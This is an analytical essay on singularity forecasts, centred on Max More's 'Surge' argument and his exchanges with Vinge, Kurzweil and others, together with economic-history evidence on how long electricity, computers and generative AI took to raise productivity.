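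Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out a singularity. From 1971 to 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. Now suppose AI systems do the research and the results increase their own capacity.

- If each doubling lets them do 10 per cent more research a year, the doublings take longer and longer, and growth slows.
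- If each doubling lets them do 20 per cent more, every doubling takes about 5 per cent less time than the last. Starting from two years, the whole infinite series would be over in about 43 years.

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty, and the historical figures measure only the difficulty. In the past, research capacity grew because firms and governments hired more people, and chips could not increase it on their own. The calculation also leaves out factories, experiments and physical limits, any of which could slow the process however many researchers there were.

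Thorstad also considers how much AI systems gain from better hardware. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a strong objection to inferring growth in intelligence directly from growth in hardware. But whether gains are linear depends on the unit of measurement. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so neither side can show from such scores alone whether it is growing linearly or exponentially.

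Chalmers had already given a reason to doubt that returns diminish quickly. Small differences in ability between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing laid the foundations of computing, which an average person would not have done. This example supports the point less than it seems to, because Turing was working on a new subject, where, according to the fishing argument, the biggest discoveries come early.

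### How far ahead can a trend be trusted?

Despite these problems, extrapolation can work well over short periods. The Alignment Forum's entry on *technological forecasting* mentions Béla Nagy's database of performance curves, which shows similar trends in many technologies. Whether such a trend is an exponential or an early S-curve makes little difference to a short-term forecast.

In 2016 J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond put the errors of such forecasts on a statistical footing, using past records of the costs of many technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a quantity changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock of typical size σ. A forecaster who estimates the trend from m years of data and looks h years ahead then faces two sources of error. The future shocks add up to about σ√h. The estimated trend is itself slightly wrong, by about σ/√m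 a year, and over h years this grows to hσ/√m. Together they give a typical error of:

σ·√(h + h²/m)

The second part grows in proportion to the horizon, so it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

The formula assumes that the trend continues. The table below compares its errors with those of a forecaster who mistakes an S-curve for an exponential. The quantity starts at 5 per cent of its ceiling and grows at about 10 per cent a year. The forecaster has 20 years of data, and the yearly shocks are typically 5 per cent.

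| Years ahead | Typical error from random shocks | Error from missing the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 per cent | 1 per cent too high |
| 20 | 37 per cent | 19 per cent too high |
| 40 | 73 per cent | 3 times the true figure |
| 60 | a factor of 2.2 | 16 times the true figure |

For about two decades, the unseen ceiling causes less error than ordinary noise, and a simple trend line is hard to improve on. After that, the ceiling causes most of the error, and a margin calculated from the scatter of past data leaves this out. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years and Roodman's of eight are of this kind, so they describe how uncertain the date would be if the law of growth never changed.

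## What did Max More mean by a Surge instead of a Singularity?

Max More argued that even if machines keep improving as fast as forecasters expect, the people and organisations that have to use them may not keep up. This objection differs from ceilings and diminishing returns, which slow the technology itself. More was an unlikely sceptic, because he had co-founded the Extropians, a network of enthusiasts for longer lives and enhanced minds, and looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself.

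More first argued for a Surge in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) republished eight of the comments, including More's.

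More doubted two assumptions in Vinge's forecast. The first was that once machines reached the human level, far greater intelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. The second was that the world would then change completely within hours, days or at most a few weeks. His case for a Surge depends only on doubting the second. Even if superhuman machines appeared overnight, he expected their effects to take much longer.

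### From human-level to superhuman minds

More had no doubt that someone would eventually build a machine as intelligent as a person, and he accepted that engineers could then make it think faster. But speed alone has limits, as Vinge himself had said: a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. A very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get help from slower minds. In More's view, a few such minds would make little difference. Millions of them working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but no radical break.

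His other reason was that human-level minds already exist. Cognitive scientists can do a great deal of thinking at once by dividing a problem among many people, but they have not raised human intelligence to a new level. More saw no reason why machines should manage it sooner without better ideas about what intelligence is. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

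The point about experiments is the stronger of the two. If a project needs a year of thought and a year of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster only cuts it from two years to just over one. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time taken by each round of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That time can't reach zero if each round includes an experiment with a fixed minimum length.

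But neither Vinge nor Kurzweil expects literal infinity, and the minimum time could be short. An AI system that tests changes to its own software might have results within a week. If each weekly round made it 10 per cent better, it would be about 140 times better after a year.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's doubt about superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised, and tried to answer it. He thought cognitive scientists' failure to make themselves smarter was weak evidence about a program that can read and edit its own code, because people cannot rewrite their own brains. Such a program would also combine human judgement with a computer's speed. Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov would wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, and a fraction of a second later he would have examined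 a million moves. By this reasoning, a machine with every human ability would already be well past the human level.

Yudkowsky expected progress to stall earlier, while the program could tune its code but did not yet understand its own design, and then to shoot past human intelligence. But he conceded to More that any mind might meet a barrier at the human level, since all people have roughly the same intelligence. He also conceded that a program short of computing power might stay at that level for years, ten at most, while hardware doubled two or three more times.

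That answer rebuts the comparison with cognitive scientists, but it does not settle the speed. Ten years is a guess. It overlaps with the low end of More's range and is much longer than the "month or two" that Vinge had mentioned.

Vinge replied to More by describing how machines might never reach human intelligence. In this scenario, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, so each thousandfold gain in computing power adds the same fixed amount. Large software projects keep failing, and analysts in 2050 explain why this was obvious all along. Vinge said he would bet on failure if programmers went on specifying every step, but he thought the Singularity was likely if they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology. Today's neural networks, whose behaviour nobody writes out line by line, look much more like the second case. However, Vinge's test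 concerns whether superhuman machines are possible, and More never denied that they were.

### Why the world would not change overnight

More thought the idea of an overnight transformation came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously," he wrote, "the effects on the world will be continuous." He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence that wants to change the world needs plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines.
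2. Large organisations dominate the economy and are slower than it is, so it mostly has to work at their pace.
3. As it becomes part of the economy, it speeds up the processes around it, each by a fraction.
4. Growth therefore accelerates, but the curve never comes close to vertical.

He gave the example of businesses, which had used computers for decades but had begun to show productivity gains only in the previous few years, as they reorganised their work around the machines.

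More thought the size of the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they surpassed people. One or a few would hardly speed up the economy. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from people joining themselves closely to machines. In that case it could spread widely and bring faster change, though still not a Singularity.

More himself allowed an exception: physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, arrived before the superintelligence. Bostrom, whose comment Brin and colleagues also reprinted, expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly. If Bostrom was right, most physical changes could happen without the delay More predicted. Somebody would still have to build the first such machines in ordinary laboratories and factories, so the delay would apply at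 least once, though it might not apply again.

Vinge made much the same point to another contributor, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Benford had said that "a simple resistive term", something like friction in an equation, can remove any singularity, and that such resistance always exists. Vinge was curious about what form the resistance would take, but thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and little need of anyone left behind. This is Vinge's main disagreement with More, whose second step assumes that a superintelligence keeps depending on slow organisations. As long as it does, they set its pace. If it can build its own factories and power stations, it may change very fast while human society changes slowly.

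Vinge also expected little resistance from old investments. Regions with expensive, outdated equipment had often been slow to replace it, but he thought new technology would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it anyway. That is plausible for equipment, but More's example was about companies that had already bought the computers and still had to learn how to work with them.

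On the speed of the transition, Vinge referred More to an argument from simulation. Natural selection tests designs at the speed of the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, which is several orders of magnitude faster. Computers that run simulations faster than brains would bring another jump, and progress might look vertical from a human point of view. In a mailing-list post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson complained that Vinge had not supplied an analysis to support so radical a claim. Growth had sped up greatly over 100,000 years while brains ran at the same speed, and it had sped up very little during a century of ever faster computers. The argument from simulation also doesn't address More's question, which was how long everyone else would take to use the better designs that faster simulation produces.

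On the list, Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might one day produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold everything together. He called this "social shear". Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the rate at which people absorbed change had always limited growth.

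Hanson's reply supports More on the importance of inertia, but it also weakens the case for a Surge. If slow absorption has always limited growth, then the historical figures for output already include its effect, and output still accelerated for centuries. Inertia could flatten the output curve only if institutions fell further behind technology than they used to. The price of computing doesn't already include the effect of slow absorption, because it measures what people can buy rather than what they manage to do with it.

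### Three kinds of Singularity

In 1998 More had expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Four years later, in the published dialogue with Kurzweil, he treated the Surge as one kind of Singularity and said he did expect it. He distinguished three:

- **A prediction horizon.** This is Vinge's sense of the word. Some people attach a date to the horizon, and others think it moves forward as we do.
- **An AI-Singularity.** Superintelligent machines follow immediately on human-level ones and run away from humanity, which has no guaranteed place in what comes next. More associated this version with Moravec.
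- **A Surge.** Technology transforms the human condition rapidly but without a sudden break, and the rate of change need not come anywhere near infinity.

He thought the third still deserved the name. It would be very short by historical standards, and it would end in a "posthuman" condition that people today could hardly understand, without ageing and with far greater intelligence. But different people could be at different stages at the same time. More thought it fairly likely, for instance, that people would live much longer before anyone became superintelligent.

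More placed the change no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He was reluctant to name a date partly because he feared it would tempt people to wait for technology to save them. He already knew life-extension enthusiasts who neglected diet and exercise because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. The timing also mattered for financial planning, since someone who expects 50 more years of ordinary human life has reason to save heavily, while someone who expects 25 might prefer to spend.

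More and Kurzweil agreed that computing was improving at an extraordinary rate, but More doubted whether a curve for the development of technology also described its use. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone all took decades to have widespread effects. He said that psychological and cultural habits slow change by acting as "future shock absorbers".

His main evidence came from his own work with businesses. Many were installing customer relationship management software, which tracks a company's dealings with its customers, and these projects had a notoriously high failure rate. More attributed the failures to bad planning and to companies not changing their procedures and employees' incentives to suit the software, rather than to the software itself. He also blamed similar slowness to adapt for part of the dot-com crash, since many of the failed businesses had needed consumers to change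 their behaviour.

More admitted he could not model such brakes, which might delay the transition by only a couple of years, or perhaps by 20. He also expected them to release late, once people understood their own minds and societies well enough to alter them. Habit would then stop holding progress back, and practice would catch up with technology. So Kurzweil's equations might overstate progress in the early stages and understate it in the last ones, and events would converge on his curve as the Singularity approached.

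That makes the last part of More's path steeper than Kurzweil's. Suppose a technology doubles in power every year and its use trails ten years behind. Use is then about a thousandfold below the curve. To catch up over the next 20 years, use has to double 30 times, or once every eight months. The drag More describes would therefore delay the change and concentrate it near the end, rather than spread it over a longer time.

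The delay is also in tension with the convergence. If practice has fully caught up by the time of the Singularity, the Singularity isn't late, so a delay of up to 20 years is possible only if the catch-up is partial. More's tentative wording allows for that, but he didn't say how much of the lag he expected to remain.

### Stones in a stream

Kurzweil did not think social resistance would matter much. He said that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had not changed the underlying trends, and that after each recession the economy had returned to the path it would have followed anyway. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicts that a crisis will stop progress, but More also thought a crisis was unlikely to do so, except locally and temporarily. The resistance he had in mind is ordinary and permanent, so it would not show up as a dip after a bad year.

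Kurzweil compared obstacles to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He pointed to the American controversy over stem cells, where opposition to therapeutic cloning had pushed scientists to look for ways of converting one type of cell directly into another, which he expected to be the better method anyway. The comparison works when an obstacle blocks one route and others lead to the same place, but it fits More's business cases badly. A company that has to retrain its staff and rewrite its pay scheme before new software is of any use can't bypass those changes.

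Kurzweil's answer was that companies unable to master change would not be the ones to thrive. Competition does limit how long a slow firm can delay progress. But a faster firm needs years to grow, win customers and hire workers, and competition works only where rivals exist. A country has one supreme court and one drug regulator, so people can't switch to a faster one if these are slow.

His most effective reply was that adoption itself was speeding up. He showed More a chart in which successive inventions had taken less and less time to reach a quarter of the US population. More had already mostly accepted this. If the lags keep shrinking, a delay estimated from electricity or the telephone is too long. But the chart measures only how many people have a device. The companies in More's example had the software and were getting little from it, a problem that purchase rates don't measure.

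Kurzweil also rejected More's claim that slower parts of society hold back faster ones. He pointed out that some people still ploughed with oxen, and that this had not appreciably slowed Intel's work on microprocessors. Slow sectors hold back a fast one only if the fast one needs something from them, and a chipmaker needs nothing from a farmer with an ox. The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of a Singularity in chip design.

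But More was writing about the effect of chips on everything else, and there the example supports him, since decades of faster processors had not replaced the ox. Kurzweil also looked beyond chips and defined the Singularity as a rupture in history. He put it sixteen years after a machine passes the Turing test, a lag about as long as the one More proposed. Kurzweil noted that More's best guess was perhaps five years later than his own date of 2045.

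### From a delay to a plateau

In 2002 More and Kurzweil could both accept the word "surge". Kurzweil applied it to his own double exponential and called it the conservative view of the Singularity. Over the next ten years, More's use of the word diverged from Kurzweil's.

More's view changed first in emphasis. In an interview from about 2006, he told Freyermuth, in *The Future Hasn't Started Yet*, that he was "a little bit of a Singularity skeptic" and did not see a single point of maximum acceleration. He still expected accelerating change and, eventually, superintelligence, but he thought many technologists overlooked the barriers that individuals and institutions put in the way. In the mid-1990s he had expected rapid progress in drugs that improve thinking, but "the future has been very slow to arrive", which he blamed on slow research and slow approval. This is only modest evidence that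 institutions slow progress, because the drugs he had tried mostly did little for him, and regulation doesn't explain that.

*Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (More, 2009) sorted possible futures into five levels of technological change: reversal, standstill, steady linear progress, Surge and Singularity. At each level, change could emerge from many separate decisions or be imposed by a central authority, so a Surge could be "emergent" or "forced". More offered these as scenarios to prepare for, not as a forecast, because he thought Kurzweil's success had reduced the discussion to being for or against the Singularity.

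He called the Surge level "constrained" exponential progress. In a Surge, change accelerates overall, but technology sometimes slows before surging ahead again. He expected much more change between 2010 and 2060 than in the previous fifty years. The Singularity level covered any sudden arrival of superintelligence and any double-exponential progress. So Kurzweil's curve, which Kurzweil had called a surge in 2002, now counted as a Singularity.

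More's list of factors that could slow progress had also grown. Alongside slow adoption and organisational inertia, he named cognitive biases, money already sunk in older technology, activist opposition and the costs of regulation, with US nuclear power as his example. He also included the failure to achieve superintelligent AI, which differs from the other factors because institutions can't be slow to absorb a machine that nobody has built. If progress were slow for that reason, we couldn't use it to judge how sluggish institutions are.

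More departs most clearly from his earlier Surge in *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), an article on the website 33rd Square that quotes him at length. He says there that a surge "doesn't last forever" and that it gradually tails off or flattens, perhaps to be followed by others. His 1998 and 2002 versions don't support a forecast of a plateau, because growth in both keeps accelerating, and in the 2002 version it eventually catches up with Kurzweil's curve.

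In 2012 More added a new objection, that the Singularity seems to assume that many technologies converge and take off at the same pace. This has little to do with institutions, since batteries, drugs and computer chips could improve at different rates even if everyone adopted each new product the day it came out. It is a good reason to expect several waves instead of one, but social inertia would then be only part of the explanation.

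More does not explain why habits, sunk costs and slow organisations would cause a plateau. In 2002 he gave them as reasons for a delay, and expected practice to catch up in the end. A plateau requires something else as well, such as resistance that grows as technology advances, or a limit on the technology itself. The 2012 statement also contrasts the Surge with a curve that becomes vertical in a finite time. Moravec's equations produce such a curve but Kurzweil's do not, so the contrast overstates the disagreement.

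### Back to the brakes in 2025

More returned to the subject in 2025 with a series on his Substack newsletter. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August.

In the June essay, More largely updates his 1998 comment. He again disputes the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and argues that a superintelligence would have to fit into an existing economy, resulting in a surge. He also gives more detail about the business software from the 2002 dialogue. Systems for managing customer relationships work only if salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads, and no improvement in the software will solve that problem. His new emphasis is on the differences between countries' rules for AI, which could make adoption uneven across the world.

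In August More separated three meanings of "Singularity", as he had done with Kurzweil: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. He also asked whether people could do anything to keep the first while avoiding the other two. In the earlier texts a Surge is what will probably happen because the world is slow. Here it becomes something people might try to bring about, so a slow institution could be useful. Vinge had said something similar in 1998, when he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one because it would be so much safer.

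A reader of the August essay questioned whether change was accelerating at all. US productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985, the reader wrote, but by only 79 per cent over the next 35 years. Annual growth fell from about 2.1 to 1.7 per cent. More accepted that recent decades offered little evidence of smooth exponential growth. He added that many believers in the Singularity expect a break in the trend, a "phase change", and that AI might yet speed up growth, though there was no sign of this so far.

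His answer defends a sudden Singularity better than it defends the Surge. A sudden Singularity does not require growth to accelerate beforehand, but a Surge in either his 1998 or 2002 sense is supposed to build up continuously, and More said in 2002 that the world was already at the near edge of the transition. Productivity growth has not sped up in the decades since. He could reply that the drag has been strong and the catch-up is still to come, or that the world is between two waves. Either may be true, but he would need a way to distinguish them from a future in which no surge is coming.

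### What an observer would see

More described a sudden Singularity as one in which almost everything changes within weeks of the first superhuman machine. His own versions each differ from this in a separate way.

| Version of the Surge | Path of change | What it predicts that a sudden Singularity does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Continuous acceleration | Years after the first superhuman machine, most organisations still work in recognisable ways, and the economy speeds up as such machines become more numerous |
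| 2002 | A lag, then a late catch-up | Technology runs far ahead of its use for a time, then use improves faster than technology, and people become posthuman at different times |
| 2009 | Acceleration with pauses | Progress slows at least once and then speeds up beyond its earlier pace |
| 2012 | A rise that tails off, perhaps repeatedly | Growth levels off, and different technologies peak at different times |

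The 1998 version is the easiest to test, because it concerns the interval between a definite event and its effects. Vinge's forecast of a transformation within months would be wrong if superhuman machines had existed for five years and growth had risen only gradually, while More would be wrong if the world had changed beyond recognition in the first few weeks. The test can't begin until such machines exist, but Vinge suggested two signs that might come earlier. The most effective research organisations would stop running short of scientists and engineers, and unemployment caused by technology would persist instead of ending as people moved to new kinds of work. A Surge could also produce both signs, but more slowly, so they would show that a transformation had begun but not how abrupt it would be.

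Testing the 2002 version of More's Surge requires measuring both what the best technology can do and what people do with it. If More is right, the gap between the two should widen and later close. A gap that only widens would support his claim about inertia but contradict his claim about convergence.

The later versions are much harder to refute. If change can come as a series of surges, a boom counts as a surge and a slowdown counts as the pause before the next one. More doesn't say how long the surges last, how high the plateaus are, or how to tell when a pause has become permanent.

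## How long have economies taken to absorb a new technology?

More's argument for a Surge rests on the historical claim that people and firms take years or decades to make good use of a new technology. His evidence came largely from failed software projects. Economic historians have studied the question more closely, especially for electricity, which took about forty years to transform American factories. The absorption lag, the time between when a technology becomes available and when it shows up in widespread use or output, depends heavily on what one counts. A technology can reach a country, and even most of its people, long before anyone reorganises work around it.

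### One big motor, then many small ones

The economic historian Paul David discussed the case of electricity in a short 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). According to History News Network's summary, light bulbs were available by 1879 and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

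A factory of the time typically had one large steam engine. It turned a line of heavy shafts, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, so owners packed them into multi-storey buildings, and half-finished goods travelled back and forth between departments. Owners often had to stop the whole plant to change one section.

The obvious way to electrify such a factory was to replace the steam engine with a large motor. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that this brought few of the benefits because the rest of the factory stayed the same. The owner might save some energy, but *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) put energy at only 0.5 to 3 per cent of total production costs. Even a motor that halved the energy bill would have cut total costs by at most 1.5 per cent.

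Many factories then moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that owners often just added these motors to the equipment they already had. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Because power now travelled by wire, the walls no longer had to support shafts, and owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also place machines anywhere, and so arrange them in the order of the work. Factories could save far more on handling materials than on energy. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that handling made up more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

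David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and David and Wright's paper give figures for how long an economy took to absorb a new technology.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving machinery in US manufacturing |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

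For about three decades before the end of the First World War, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries. This faster growth began about 38 years after the first power stations opened.

David points out that the arithmetic of adoption should make the largest productivity gains come late. Suppose that a new method needs half as much labour and capital per unit of output as the old one, and that its share of output, f, rises along an S-curve. Average input per unit is then 1 − f/2, so productivity grows at the rate (df/dt)/(2 − f). The method spreads fastest when f is 50 per cent, but the denominator keeps shrinking as f rises, so productivity growth peaks later, when f is about 59 per cent. A technology can therefore look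 disappointing for decades whether it will eventually succeed or fail, and David warned readers not to treat the electrical timetable as a prediction for computers.

Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. Higher wages also contributed, because they gave firms a strong reason to save labour. The First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose, relative to prices, to between 50 and 70 per cent above their level of a decade earlier.

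### Why factory owners waited

Damron's study of North Carolina shows the delay in more detail because it follows individual factories. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Factories that electrified increased their output and productivity compared with those that did not, yet many owners waited to make the change.

Damron found three obstacles to electrification. Factories that ran on water power switched more slowly than those that ran on steam, which suggests that their owners' existing investment in water power held them back. Partnerships and individual owners switched less readily than corporations, probably because they found it harder to raise capital. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not yet reach much further. Price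 also mattered. David reports that the price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by about 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920.

The lag depended on how long equipment lasted, how easily firms could borrow, and how fast utilities built the network. It had little to do with the psychological and cultural habits that More emphasised in 2002. An owner who replaced a serviceable factory before it wore out would have lost money. A technology that reaches people over existing cables, on devices they already own, avoids much of this delay. Firms may still need time to redesign the work, which is the kind of delay More saw in his clients.

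### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to David's figures, growth in output per hour in American business fell from about 3.1 per cent a year between 1950 and 1972 to 1.3 per cent between 1972 and 1988, and to 0.8 per cent between 1988 and 1996, when firms were filling their offices with computers.

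David weighed three explanations for this "productivity paradox". The statistics might be missing real gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the change might take a long time. He favoured the third but thought the first was partly true. For example, an airline that answers its telephones all night helps its customers, but the service hardly shows up in measured output.

Computers were also still a small part of the economy's equipment. They supplied 0.56 per cent of the services of all business equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. David concluded that the United States in the late 1980s was about as far along in adopting computers as its factories had been in adopting electricity at the beginning of the twentieth century. If so, Solow made his complaint at about the same stage of adoption as David's imaginary observer of 1900, who saw little happening.

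Many firms bought personal computers but kept their old mainframes and used the new machines as terminals for them, much as factory owners had attached motors to the shafts they already had. Writing a letter on a computer also involved choosing formats, maintaining equipment and archiving files. David suspected that such extra tasks could use up the time the computer had saved.

He also discusses prices, which raise a problem for anyone who infers social change from Kurzweil's curve. By Kurzweil's 2001 formula, computing speed per dollar was doubling about every sixteen months in 1990. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that the price of computer services, meaning hardware and software together, fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993. At that rate it halves in eight or nine years. Larger operating systems absorbed much of the extra speed, and programs gained features that most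 people never used. Another economist, Jack Triplett, thought Sichel's method understated the fall. But unless the error was enormous, the price of a calculation was falling much faster than the price of getting something done with a computer.

Productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1995 and 1998, one percentage point faster than in the first half of the decade. More had this improvement in mind in 1998, and its timing fits his explanation that firms first had to reorganise.

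The improvement did not last. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk to Australian policymakers, Syverson (2022) reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Australia's fell from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent a year. So computers brought the United States roughly a decade of faster growth, after a long wait. That is more like one of the waves in More's 2012 version of the Surge than the continuous acceleration he described in 1998.

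### Investment that the accounts miss

Official figures may mislead while firms are reorganising. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out that firms have to invest in new processes, training and business models before a technology such as the computer pays off. National accounts record few of these investments, because better ways of working are not bought and sold.

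A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesigning its work around new software. Output falls to 90 units while the workforce stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, even though those ten people are making something valuable. A year later they return to their old jobs, and the firm produces 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise only reverses the earlier drop. On a chart, measured productivity traces a J, first down and then up.

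Almost any disappointing figure could be explained as the bottom of a J unless someone measured the hidden investment separately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that investment from the stock market, where investors often value firms well above the assets on their books. With hidden investment included, they estimate that US productivity (output relative to labour and capital) was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017.

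This is a large correction to the level of productivity, but it explains little of the slowdown after 2004. The ratio of corrected to official productivity rose from 1.113 in 2004 to 1.159 in 2017, an increase of about 4 per cent. The official figures understated growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, whereas growth in US output per hour had slowed by more than one point. Hidden investment in AI was still small at the time of these estimates, though it was growing.

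### First use and heavy use

Electricity and computers are two cases from one rich country, so they don't show how typical such delays are. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) extended the list of technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added newer digital and energy technologies.

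| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average time from invention to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 45 years |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 years |
| *How do new technologies diffuse* | 31 | 139 | 41 years |

These averages are a poor guide to how long American firms will need to absorb AI, because they combine rich and poor countries, and inventions from mechanical spinning to the internet. Even without the top and bottom tenths, the longest lags in Comin and Mestieri's estimates are about ten times the shortest.

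The method also separates how late a country adopts a technology from how intensively it uses it. A country with one telephone exchange has adopted the telephone, for example, but most of its people may never make a call. On a graph of yearly use, two countries' curves may have the same shape but start at different times, and the horizontal distance between them is the adoption lag. If the later curve also stays lower after the researchers allow for differences in income, the vertical distance shows how much less intensively that country uses the technology.

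The lag before countries adopt a new technology has shortened greatly. Comin (2016) notes that steamships took very long to spread, and much longer outside the West than within it, while mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other. But for most of the past two centuries, the gap widened between how intensively Western countries and the rest used each technology. Comin and Mestieri, quoted in the blog post *technologies and their diffusion* (2018), put the average intensity in non-Western countries at 47 per cent of the Western level.

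Some of the evidence gives more support to the idea that deep use is speeding up too. In the most recent data, the gap in intensity has begun to narrow. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries have caught up with one another three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in earlier ones. They also found that the spread of a technology does not follow an S-curve when they measure intensity. That makes sense, because the number of calls people make can keep rising even after the share of people with a telephone reaches its limit of 100 per cent.

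The adoption chart that Kurzweil showed More covers only ownership. Judging whether society is absorbing technology faster requires four dates: when somebody first uses a technology, when most people have it, when they use it intensively, and when output rises as a result. The first two have clearly moved closer to the date of invention. The cross-country evidence on the third is mixed.

For the fourth, the answer depends on the starting date. Electricity took about 38 years from the first power stations to the surge of 1919. Computers took 24 years counting from the microprocessor in 1971, which would mean that the lag had shrunk by more than a third. But businesses had been using computers since the early 1950s, and counting from then gives a lag of over forty years. Two cases with such uncertain starting dates cannot establish a trend, so Kurzweil's claim holds for ownership but remains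 unproven for the effects that More was writing about.

### How deeply do people use AI?

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, spread quickly among individuals. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users by October 2025. In a US survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55 per cent of adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2025, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. Personal computers had reached about 20 per cent, and the internet about 30 per cent, a similar length of time after their mass-market launches.

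Use measured in hours was far lower. The same survey found that American workers spent 5.7 per cent of their working hours using generative AI, up from 4.1 per cent nine months earlier. They thought it saved them time equal to between 1 and 2 per cent of all hours worked. Firms were slower still to use AI to produce goods or services. The US Census Bureau found that the share doing so rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent in August 2025.

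The measured effects within firms depend on the setting. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained the most. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with official records of their earnings and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but the records showed no effect on earnings or hours and were precise enough to rule out average effects above 1 per cent.

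The two results are compatible. The support agents had one repetitive task and a tool built for it, whereas most of the Danes were fitting a general-purpose chatbot into jobs that otherwise stayed the same, rather like the factories that swapped a steam engine for a motor. All these figures predate the more capable systems of 2026, and use has surely grown since. By these figures, AI reached half the adult population after its launch much faster than earlier technologies did, but its share of working time was still small, so an acceleration in Kurzweil's sense can happen at the same time as a delay in More's.

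### Fifteen minutes for a prescription, twelve weeks for permission

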